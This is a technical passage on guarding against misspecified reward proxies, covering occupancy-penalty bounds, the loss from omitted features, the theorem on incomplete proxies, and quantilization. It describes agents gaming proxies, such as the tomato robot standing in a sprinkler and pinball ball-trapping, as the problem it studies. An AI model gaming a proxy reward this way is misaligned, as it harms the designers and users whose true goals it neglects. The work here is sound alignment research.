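Here $z$ has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with the proxy. It represents everything the designer might care about that the proxy doesn't measure, and the adversary can choose any such $z$.

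Let $L(s,a)=\mu_\pi(s,a)/\mu_0(s,a)$ be how many times more often the new policy visits a pair than the reference policy does. Weighting by $L$ turns an average over the reference policy's visits into an average over the new policy's, which we can write as $\mathbb{E}_\pi$. The policy's value is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]=r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde u]+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_0[L\,z].$$

The adversary wants $z$ to be low wherever $L$ is high. How much damage this can do depends on how much $L$ varies, which the *chi-squared divergence* measures: $\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_0[(L-1)^2]$. Part of that variation lines up with the proxy and accounts for $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde u]^2$ of the total. The adversary can't exploit this part because $z$ has no correlation with the proxy. Setting $z$ against the remainder gives the maximin problem

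$$\max_\pi\;\; r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde u]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde u]^2}.$$

A penalty for departing from the reference policy has replaced the search over infinitely many rewards. For example, a delivery robot following the reference policy makes equal numbers of fast and quiet, fast and noisy, slow and quiet, and slow and noisy trips. The proxy gives 1 to a fast trip and −1 to a slow one, and $r$ is 0.6.

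| Policy | Proxy score | $\chi^2$ | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always fast, half of the trips noisy | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Always fast and noisy | 1 | 3 | −0.53 |
| Always fast and quiet | 1 | 3 | −0.53 |

Making every trip fast brings no penalty, because the change is entirely in the proxy's direction. Also making every trip noisy brings a large penalty, even though no one specified that noise might matter. The worst candidate for that policy gives −0.53 to a fast, noisy trip and 1.73 to a fast, quiet one. Making every trip quiet brings the same penalty, although most people would welcome it, because the set contains no information about whether noise or quiet is better.

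If the robot's state description doesn't record noise, the two kinds of fast trip become the same state-action pair. All three fast policies then have a $\chi^2$ of 1 and a certified worst value of 0.6, but the policy that always makes noise could still be worth −0.53 to the designer.

### Two conditions for the guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that the quantity in the maximin problem is a lower bound on how much the new policy improves on the reference policy under the true utility. The theorem has two conditions:

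1. The true utility is in $U_r$.
2. The new policy visits only state-action pairs that the reference policy also visits.

The first condition requires a correct value of $r$ and requires the state and action to record everything the true utility depends on. For a policy with a positive proxy score, the worst value rises with $r$, so the bound still holds if the true correlation is higher than assumed, but can fail if it is lower.

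This bound, unlike a max regret bound, compares the new policy only with the reference policy, so a small certified improvement on a bad reference policy may still leave the designer with a bad policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues had already proved a bound that also requires the policy to stay where the reference policy goes. In the same notation, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u^*]\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde u]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

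This bound is looser because it counts all of $\chi^2$ against the policy, including the part aligned with the proxy. For the robot that is always fast and is noisy half the time, it guarantees 0.33 instead of 0.6. *Occupancy-regularized policy optimization* (ORPO), the method based on this bound, maximises the proxy minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

Neither method can calculate $L$ exactly in a large environment, so both estimate it from the output of a *discriminator*, a network trained to tell the new policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy.

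RLHF usually penalises changes in the choice of action instead, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two approaches are equivalent when a chatbot gives a single response to a prompt, but they can differ greatly over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a proxy that counts the cost of insulin leads to a policy that tends to give slightly less each time. Each dose is close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Chi-squared also grows faster for rare events. If the new policy visits a pair 100 times as often as the reference policy, that pair's term in the average is about 4.6 for the Kullback–Leibler divergence and 99 for chi-squared.

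Laidlaw and colleagues compared these penalties in several simulators. In the tomato world, a robot waters plants, and the proxy gives it a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears watered. The table gives the median true return over five runs.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
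| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The action penalty here uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in RLHF, and the occupancy penalty uses chi-squared divergence. Optimising the proxy alone produced a worse policy than the reference policy in all four environments, and the occupancy penalty prevented this every time. In Traffic, the occupancy penalty closed 84% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true utility. In Pandemic, it closed only 11%, presumably because good policies there are very different from the reference policy. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty that gave the best true return, which a designer with only a proxy can't measure.

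### When the true utility uses other features

Liu and colleagues also tested a *feature-based* version of their original *feature-free* method. Its candidates are weighted sums of the proxy's features with non-negative weights, subject to the same correlation constraint. They use the feature list to exclude implausible candidates that would make the policy too cautious.

In Traffic, the proxy's features are speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. The true utility replaces speed with commute time. In Pandemic, the proxy uses infections, the level of restrictions and how smoothly the restrictions change, and the true utility also includes their political cost. The researchers trained every policy on the proxy alone, then calculated its worst value under weighted sums of the proxy's features and again under weighted sums of the true utility's features.

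| Environment and policy | True return | Worst value, proxy's features | Worst value, true utility's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: ORPO | 16.91 | −0.69 | −0.83 |
| Traffic: feature-free | 12.70 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Traffic: feature-based | 16.46 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Pandemic: ORPO | −1.04 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Pandemic: feature-free | 1.25 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Pandemic: feature-based | 3.65 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

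The reference policy scores 0 in every column. When the adversary was limited to the features the feature-based policy had trained on, that policy beat the reference policy under every candidate, by at least 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic. Both guarantees failed once the adversary could use the true utility's features. The feature-free policy's worst values stayed the same to two decimal places.

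The feature-based policy still had the higher true return in both environments. Its worst value was slightly lower than the feature-free policy's in Traffic, but in Pandemic it was better even after the fall, at −0.17 compared with −1.11. Adding political cost as a feature didn't change the feature-free policy's worst value in Pandemic because that policy incurs no political cost. A designer who has most of the right features may do better with an incomplete list than with none.

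The feature-free policy also fell far short of a useful certificate. When the adversary could choose any reward in $U_r$, the policy's worst value was −268 in Traffic and −63 in Pandemic. The other policies did much worse, with ORPO at about −19,600 and −5.3 million. But the reference policy is always available and scores 0, so an exact solution to the maximin problem could never score below 0, and training had not come close to finding one. The feature-free policy did improve the true return in both environments, but the theorem could not have guaranteed this in advance.

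In another test, the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of weights on the true utility's features at each of several correlations. The feature-free policy had the highest average return and the smallest spread over a wide range of correlations, while the feature-based policy was best at particular values. Because this test measures average rather than worst-case performance, it suggests that the feature-free policy's caution also helps against less extreme candidates.

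### Choosing the correlation

$r$ is defined in terms of the true utility, so a designer who has only the proxy can't calculate it. Liu and colleagues trained a policy for each value of $r$ they tried and chose the value whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values were 0.3 for Traffic, 0.7 for Pandemic, 0.9 for Glucose, and 0.4 for both Tomato and RLHF.

The choice matters a great deal. The table shows how often the feature-free policy had a lower true return than the reference policy in four of the environments, for nine values of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9.

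| Environment | Chosen $r$ | Values of $r$ that did worse than the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 7 of 9 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | 6 of 9 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 6 of 9 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 4 of 9 |

The policies trained with the four chosen values of $r$ all beat the reference policy, so the selection rule worked here without using the true utility. The rule is hard to justify in general, because each policy's worst case is computed with the $r$ it was trained with. A higher $r$ usually means a weaker adversary, so a good score may reflect only the designer's assumption that the proxy is good. The rule also doesn't fully explain the choice for Tomato, where $r=0.2$ had a better worst-case value (−0.72 compared with −1.37), though the policy trained with it spent more time in situations the reference policy had not visited.

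The researchers suggest estimating $r$ from a sample of state-action pairs labelled with their true utility. With 100 independent pairs and a sample correlation of 0.6, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71, and a cautious designer would use the lower end. Consecutive states usually resemble each other, so a real sample would need to be larger. The researchers also suggest treating $r$ as uncertain and minimising the maximum regret over its possible values. They have not yet tested either idea.

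### Situations the reference policy never visits

If the reference policy never visits a state-action pair, that pair's reward doesn't affect the mean, the standard deviation or the correlation, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily low. Any policy that might visit the pair then has a worst-case value of minus infinity. In theory this keeps the agent to pairs the reference policy visits, but it also rules out every improvement that depends on other pairs.

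The discriminator has to recognise unfamiliar pairs, and it can miss them. In Traffic, ORPO's policy spent about 0.04% of its time on pairs that the reference policy had not visited. Training the discriminator for longer halved this share, and both maximin policies spent no time on such pairs. Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the discriminator's error. At best, the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

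They left out trajectories that included unvisited pairs when calculating worst values, and reported the time spent on those pairs separately. This can change which policy looks safest. In the tomato world, ORPO with the better-trained discriminator has a worst value of −1.09 on familiar pairs, compared with −1.37 for the feature-free policy. But ORPO spends about three times as long on unvisited pairs. The feature-free policy is safer only if the worst possible outcome on those pairs is below about −13,500, in standard deviations of the true utility. The designer can't tell from the reference policy's data whether an outcome that bad is possible.

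The Pandemic results suggest that the discriminator can miss important departures from the reference policy. The reference policy's average return is −12.01 under both the proxy and the true utility. These differ only in political cost, so the reference policy must incur almost none. The feature-based policy scores 7.60 under the proxy but only 3.65 under the true utility, so it must often reach situations that the reference policy reached rarely or never. Yet the discriminator found no unvisited pairs in Pandemic for any of the policies. Liu and colleagues say that the discriminator may have needed more training or may be unable to detect rare events.

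The missing political costs also make the −0.17 in the earlier table look too optimistic. A feature that hardly varies under the reference policy hardly affects the constraints on $U_r$, so an adversary could put a very large weight on it. Measuring $r$ would not have helped, because the proxy and the true utility are almost the same on the reference policy's data. The designer would probably have found a correlation close to 1 and removed most of the penalty.

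## How large the loss can be when a feature is missing

In the pandemic simulator, a policy trained to be robust lost its guarantee once the adversary could use one more feature, political cost. Short algebra shows how large the loss from an omitted feature can be in general.

### The extra term

Suppose the true weights $w^*$ on the represented features belong to the candidate set $W$, and the designer also cares about an omitted feature $\psi$, with weight $v$:

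$$u^*(\pi)=w^*\cdot\Phi(\pi)+v\,\psi(\pi).$$

Let $\delta$ be the certified max regret of the chosen policy $\pi$. Its true loss against any other policy $\pi'$ is

$$u^*(\pi')-u^*(\pi)=w^*\cdot\left(\Phi(\pi')-\Phi(\pi)\right)+v\left(\psi(\pi')-\psi(\pi)\right).$$

The first part is at most $\delta$, because $w^*$ is in $W$. The second is at most $|v|$ times the range of the omitted feature, which is the gap between its highest and lowest values over the available policies. Writing $\Delta_\psi$ for that range,

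$$\text{true regret}\;\le\;\delta+|v|\,\Delta_\psi.$$

In the three-plan example, C has a certified max regret of 4 and its damage adds a loss of 20, so the bound is 4 + 20 = 24. A designer who puts all the weight on feature 1 loses exactly 24 by choosing C, so no smaller bound in terms of $\delta$, $v$ and the range can hold in every case. With several omitted features, each adds its own term to the bound.

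The candidate set $W$ contains only weights on other features, so it doesn't limit either part of the added term. The weight $v$ depends on the designer, and the range depends on what the available policies can do. Asking the designer more about the weights in $W$ doesn't help either. Suppose the answers establish that the weight on feature 1 is 0.6. A and C then both score 6, so C's certified regret falls to zero, but the designer still loses 20 if the planner chooses C. If the answers had established 0.9, the planner would have chosen A and avoided the damage only by luck.

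*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a similar result for learning a reward from data. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the best reward function in a finite class $\mathcal F$, $N$ the number of observations and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. For every learner, there is a true reward that forces regret of order

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon}+R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C\log|\mathcal F|}{N}}$$

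with a probability that stays above some fixed level. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $N$, so more data shrinks only the second term. The result also covers learners that may choose a function outside the class.

A small weight can still cause a large loss if the range is large. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay in a state that is useful only as a step towards a very valuable goal. If it goes for the goal, it must wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the goal is worth 100 but the agent can reach it only once every 100 steps, for an average of 1 per step. If the proxy wrongly gives 5 to the intermediate state, the agent earns more proxy reward by staying there forever, and the designer gets nothing. The error is small compared with the goal's value, but the agent can collect it at every step. The feature in this example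 has the wrong weight rather than being missing, but the error enters the bound in the same way.

### When other features can stand in

The guarantee can survive if the represented features determine the omitted one. Suppose $\psi(\pi)=c\cdot\Phi(\pi)$ for every available policy, perhaps plus a constant that cancels when comparing policies. Then

$$w^*\cdot\Phi(\pi)+v\,\psi(\pi)=(w^*+vc)\cdot\Phi(\pi),$$

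and the original certificate holds as long as the adjusted weights $w^*+vc$ are still in $W$.

Damage meets the first condition in the three-plan example. It equals half the sum of the two feature scores, minus 5, so it is 0 for plans A and B and 1 for plan C. A weight of −20 on damage therefore lowers both feature weights by 10. For a designer who cares only about feature 1, the feature weights become −9 and −10. The guarantee fails because the candidate set allows only non-negative weights.

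If the damage were worth only −0.4, each weight would fall by 0.2. Both would stay non-negative for any designer whose original weight on feature 1 was between 0.2 and 0.8. Their sum would be 0.6 instead of 1, but dividing them by 0.6 gives a member of the set, so C's true regret would be at most 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

This exception also depends on which policies are available. It disappears if they include plan D, which has the same scores as C but does no damage. In general, if the represented features predict $\psi$ with some error, and the adjusted weights are in the set, the added term should include only the range of that error.

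### When the loss has no limit

The bound allows for a large loss but doesn't imply that one will happen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy must eventually do serious harm. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, and the designer wants more of each:

- The true utility $U(s)$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute of the state $s$.
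- A state is feasible if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ measures resource use and is also continuous and strictly increasing. Each attribute $k$ has a minimum, $b_k$.
- The proxy depends on fewer than $L$ attributes. The robot changes the state gradually and pushes the proxy as close as it can to its highest feasible value.

Their first theorem shows that if the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing, and the robot settles in some final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. This need not be bad for the designer, because the minimum may be harmless.

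Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a true utility of 16. As the system moves resources to revenue and engagement, true utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1. The loss stops there because the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity or well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

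The main theorem gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. It states that the following two claims are equivalent:

1. For every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with $U(s)\ge u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
2. For every level $u$, every continuous, strictly increasing proxy that leaves out at least one attribute, and every unmentioned attribute $k$, there is a threshold $B$ such that if $b_k<B$, true utility falls to $u$ or below as the proxy approaches its highest value.

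Compactness means that moving far enough in any direction makes the state either infeasible or worse than $u$. It fails if, for example, the robot can keep trading one unit of one attribute for one unit of another that the designer values more, without limit. Diminishing returns can rule this out, as can trades that require more and more of the first attribute. The other condition is that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. In the three-plan example, damage cannot exceed one unit, so the loss cannot exceed 24.

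The reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* were positive overall, but the meta-review (NeurIPS, 2020) records doubts about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. The theorem is about optimisation carried to its limit, and a robot that stops early may do only good.

### Minimax regret does not escape the theorem

A minimax regret planner considers many utilities, while the theorem is about a single proxy. But once the candidate set is fixed, minimising max regret is the same as maximising

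$$\tilde U(s_J)=-\max_{w\in W}\left\{h(w)-w\cdot s_J\right\},$$

where $s_J$ contains the mentioned attributes and $h(w)$ is the highest feasible value of $w\cdot s_J$. This is a single function of the mentioned attributes. If $h$ is finite and every weight in $W$ is at least some positive number, the function is continuous and strictly increasing, so the theorem applies. If some weights can be zero, raising one attribute may not change max regret, but raising all the mentioned attributes together still lowers it. The proof then works with that small change. The same argument covers maximin.

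For instance, suppose there are three attributes, all starting at 0, and the constraint is $e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}\le 3$. The designer tells the planner that the weights on the first two are non-negative and add up to 1, but doesn't mention the third. Minimax regret raises each of the first two to about 0.41 and lowers the third to its minimum. The certified max regret is 0.69 whether that minimum is −20 or −2,000. If the third attribute has a weight of 1, the designer's utility falls from 0 to about −19.6 or −1,999.6, respectively.

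Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, both under the extra assumptions that $U$ is concave and $C$ is convex. In the simpler one, the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If the proxy matches the true utility at those values, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid changing a large, unknown set of attributes. As in the rug example, the robot needs a world model that contains those attributes.

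The other remedy lets the designer replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. In the worst case this is worth nothing, because a robot could destroy a huge amount of one attribute for a tiny gain in another before the next check. The best guarantee then comes from switching it off immediately. To get a more useful result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot doesn't waste resources. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it:

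$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

If the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility, but the designer has to update the proxy before the robot changes the world too much. Combining this with the first remedy is better still, because the process converges to the best feasible state if the designer keeps choosing the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds the rest fixed.

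In this model, the designer can't *communicate* every attribute at once but knows them all well enough to compare their sensitivities. An attribute nobody has thought of would never be included in the proxy.

### A placeholder for the missing feature

Another option is to add a placeholder $g(\pi)$ for any features missing from the list. The placeholder can give each plan any value between −20 and 0. The candidate set then contains utilities that penalise C's damage, but it also contains utilities that penalise A or B by the same amount, because nothing links the placeholder to actual damage.

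For any plan, the adversary can set the placeholder to −20 for that plan and 0 for the others:

| Plan | Original max regret | Max regret with the placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 30 |
| C | 4 | 24 |

The certificate for C is now true, but C is still the best single plan. Maximin's choice doesn't change either, because each plan's worst value falls by 20.

Randomising changes the result. With the placeholder, the planner gets the smallest max regret, 16.8, by choosing A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. This reduces the chance of damage, but only because the planner spreads its choices across the plans. As the placeholder's range grows, the three probabilities approach one third each, whichever plan does the damage.

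To do better, a method needs a basis for expecting more hidden harm from one plan than from another. In the correlation-based bounds, a reference policy provides this basis. Quantilization uses the same kind of information more directly.

### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization as an alternative to maximising expected utility. The method starts from a *base distribution* $\gamma$ over actions, such as how often people take each one. A *$q$-quantilizer* ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ (the top 10% when $q=0.1$), in proportion to their base probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

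No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so the probability $Q(a)$ of choosing action $a$ is at most $\gamma(a)/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb E_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a\gamma(a)\,c(a)=\frac{\mathbb E_\gamma[c]}{q}.$$

The bound depends on how much the omitted feature lowers utility on average under ordinary behaviour, rather than on the feature's full range. Nobody has to name this effect or be able to measure it.

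Suppose people choose plan A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%. C does 20 units of damage and the others do none, so the average damage is 0.2. The derivation holds for any ranking of the actions, so a quantilizer can rank the plans by their original max regret, which puts C first and ties A and B. A 0.1-quantilizer then picks C 10% of the time and A or B 90% of the time. Its expected damage is 2, exactly ten times the base level. A minimax regret planner always picks C and does 20 units of damage. If the quantilizer splits the remaining 90% equally between A and B, its largest true regret is 6.9, compared with 24 for always choosing C.

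The choice of base distribution matters. If people picked each plan a third of the time, the top 10% would consist only of plan C, so the quantilizer would always do damage. The bound would still hold, but it would be 67, ten times the average damage of 6.7, which is too high to be useful.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides true utility into the written reward $U$ and a hidden part $I$, and assumes that $I$ averages at least $-k$ under the base distribution. If $I$ can never be positive, a quantilizer's expected true utility is at least $\mathbb E_Q[U]-k/q$. No other method that raises the base probabilities by at most a factor of $1/q$ has a better guarantee. Any method that might take an action outside the base distribution has no guarantee, because $I$ could be arbitrarily negative for that action.

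Hidden benefits weaken this result because they can offset hidden harm in the average. Suppose 90 of 100 equally common actions have a hidden benefit of 1, and the other ten have a hidden harm of 9. The average hidden harm is zero, so $k=0$. But if those ten have the highest written reward, a 0.1-quantilizer always picks one of them and causes a hidden harm of 9. Carey proves that if hidden benefits have no upper limit, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. If hidden harm has a known limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or ordinary maximisation.

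Carey also compared the methods in three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base. In the pinball task, the hidden part of the utility penalised trapping the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely. Quantilizers did better than agents that maximised the written reward in all three tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball and in a driving task. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave quantilizers a guarantee. Carey notes that they could fall short of that guarantee because they learned from a sample of demonstrations and only approximated the intended distribution.

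Long tasks are harder to protect if an agent quantilizes each step separately. Each step can make an action up to $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and these factors multiply. With $q=0.5$ and ten steps, a sequence of actions can become up to 1,024 times as likely. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilizing once over complete policies avoids the multiplication but requires a base distribution over policies.

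According to the post *when to use quantilization*, this requires the designer to capture everything important in either the written reward or the demonstrations. A person who never mentions the vase but walks around it meets this condition. The engineer who forgot lava meets it only if the base distribution shows how people behave near lava. As with the correlation-based bounds, the comparison is only with the base distribution, so regret can still be high.

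### Learning decisions without a class of utilities

*Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that the true utility belongs to a known class. A situation $x$ is drawn from some distribution, the learner makes a decision $y$, and the utility $u^*(x,y)$ can be any function with values between 0 and 1. The designer chooses a set $\mathcal F$ of decision rules instead of a set of utilities, and the learner tries to do almost as well as the best rule in $\mathcal F$.

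Learning such an unrestricted utility for every situation is impossible in general, so the method estimates it only for a sample of $n$ situations and picks the decision rule that does best on them. The result carries over to new situations because the method limits the set of decision rules it can pick from.

The method needs an expert who can compare groups of decisions. In a *$k$-comparison*, the expert sees up to $k$ situations with two lists of decisions and says which list has the higher total utility. For example, suppose a system must misread either some stop signs or some postboxes. An expert who only gives the correct label for each image, or compares two decisions about one image, never reveals which mistake is worse.

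Suppose misreading a stop sign is the worst mistake in the sample and $k=16$. The program first has the expert choose between getting eight postboxes right and getting four stop signs right. As long as the expert prefers the stop signs, the program halves their number, to two and then one. Each answer halves the range for the postbox's value. This is much like a standard gamble, but with repeated cases in place of probabilities.

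With error-free answers and two possible decisions, the loss relative to the best rule in $\mathcal F$ is at most

$$\text{sampling error}+\frac{2u_{\max}}{k}\times\text{share of the sample that the best rule gets wrong}.$$

Here $u_{\max}$ is the loss from the worst mistake in the sample. For suitable sets of rules, the sampling error shrinks as $n$ grows, but the second term shrinks only as $k$ grows. Bhatia and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the $1/k$ rate in the worst case. If some rule gets the whole sample right, the second term is zero, so not knowing the utility matters only when every rule makes a mistake on the sample.

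This approach can handle a feature that nobody listed, because the expert judges whole situations. In return, it makes other demands:

- The utility must have known limits, and one very costly mistake makes the others harder to measure. If the worst mistake costs 20 and ordinary ones cost about 1, then with $k=16$ each estimate can be off by 2.5. Getting within 0.5 takes comparisons of 80 situations.
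- The sampled situations must be independent and come from the same distribution as those the system will face. The system's decisions can't affect which situations come next, so the result doesn't cover a robot whose early actions determine whether it later meets lava.
- The expert must be able to add up utilities over many cases. Bhatia and colleagues warn that larger comparisons could make answers noisier or biased, and leave this trade-off to future work.

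The description $x$ also has to include whatever the utility depends on. If it leaves out whether the vase is broken, no rule in $\mathcal F$ can treat a broken vase differently from an intact one, so even an expert who can see the vase doesn't help.
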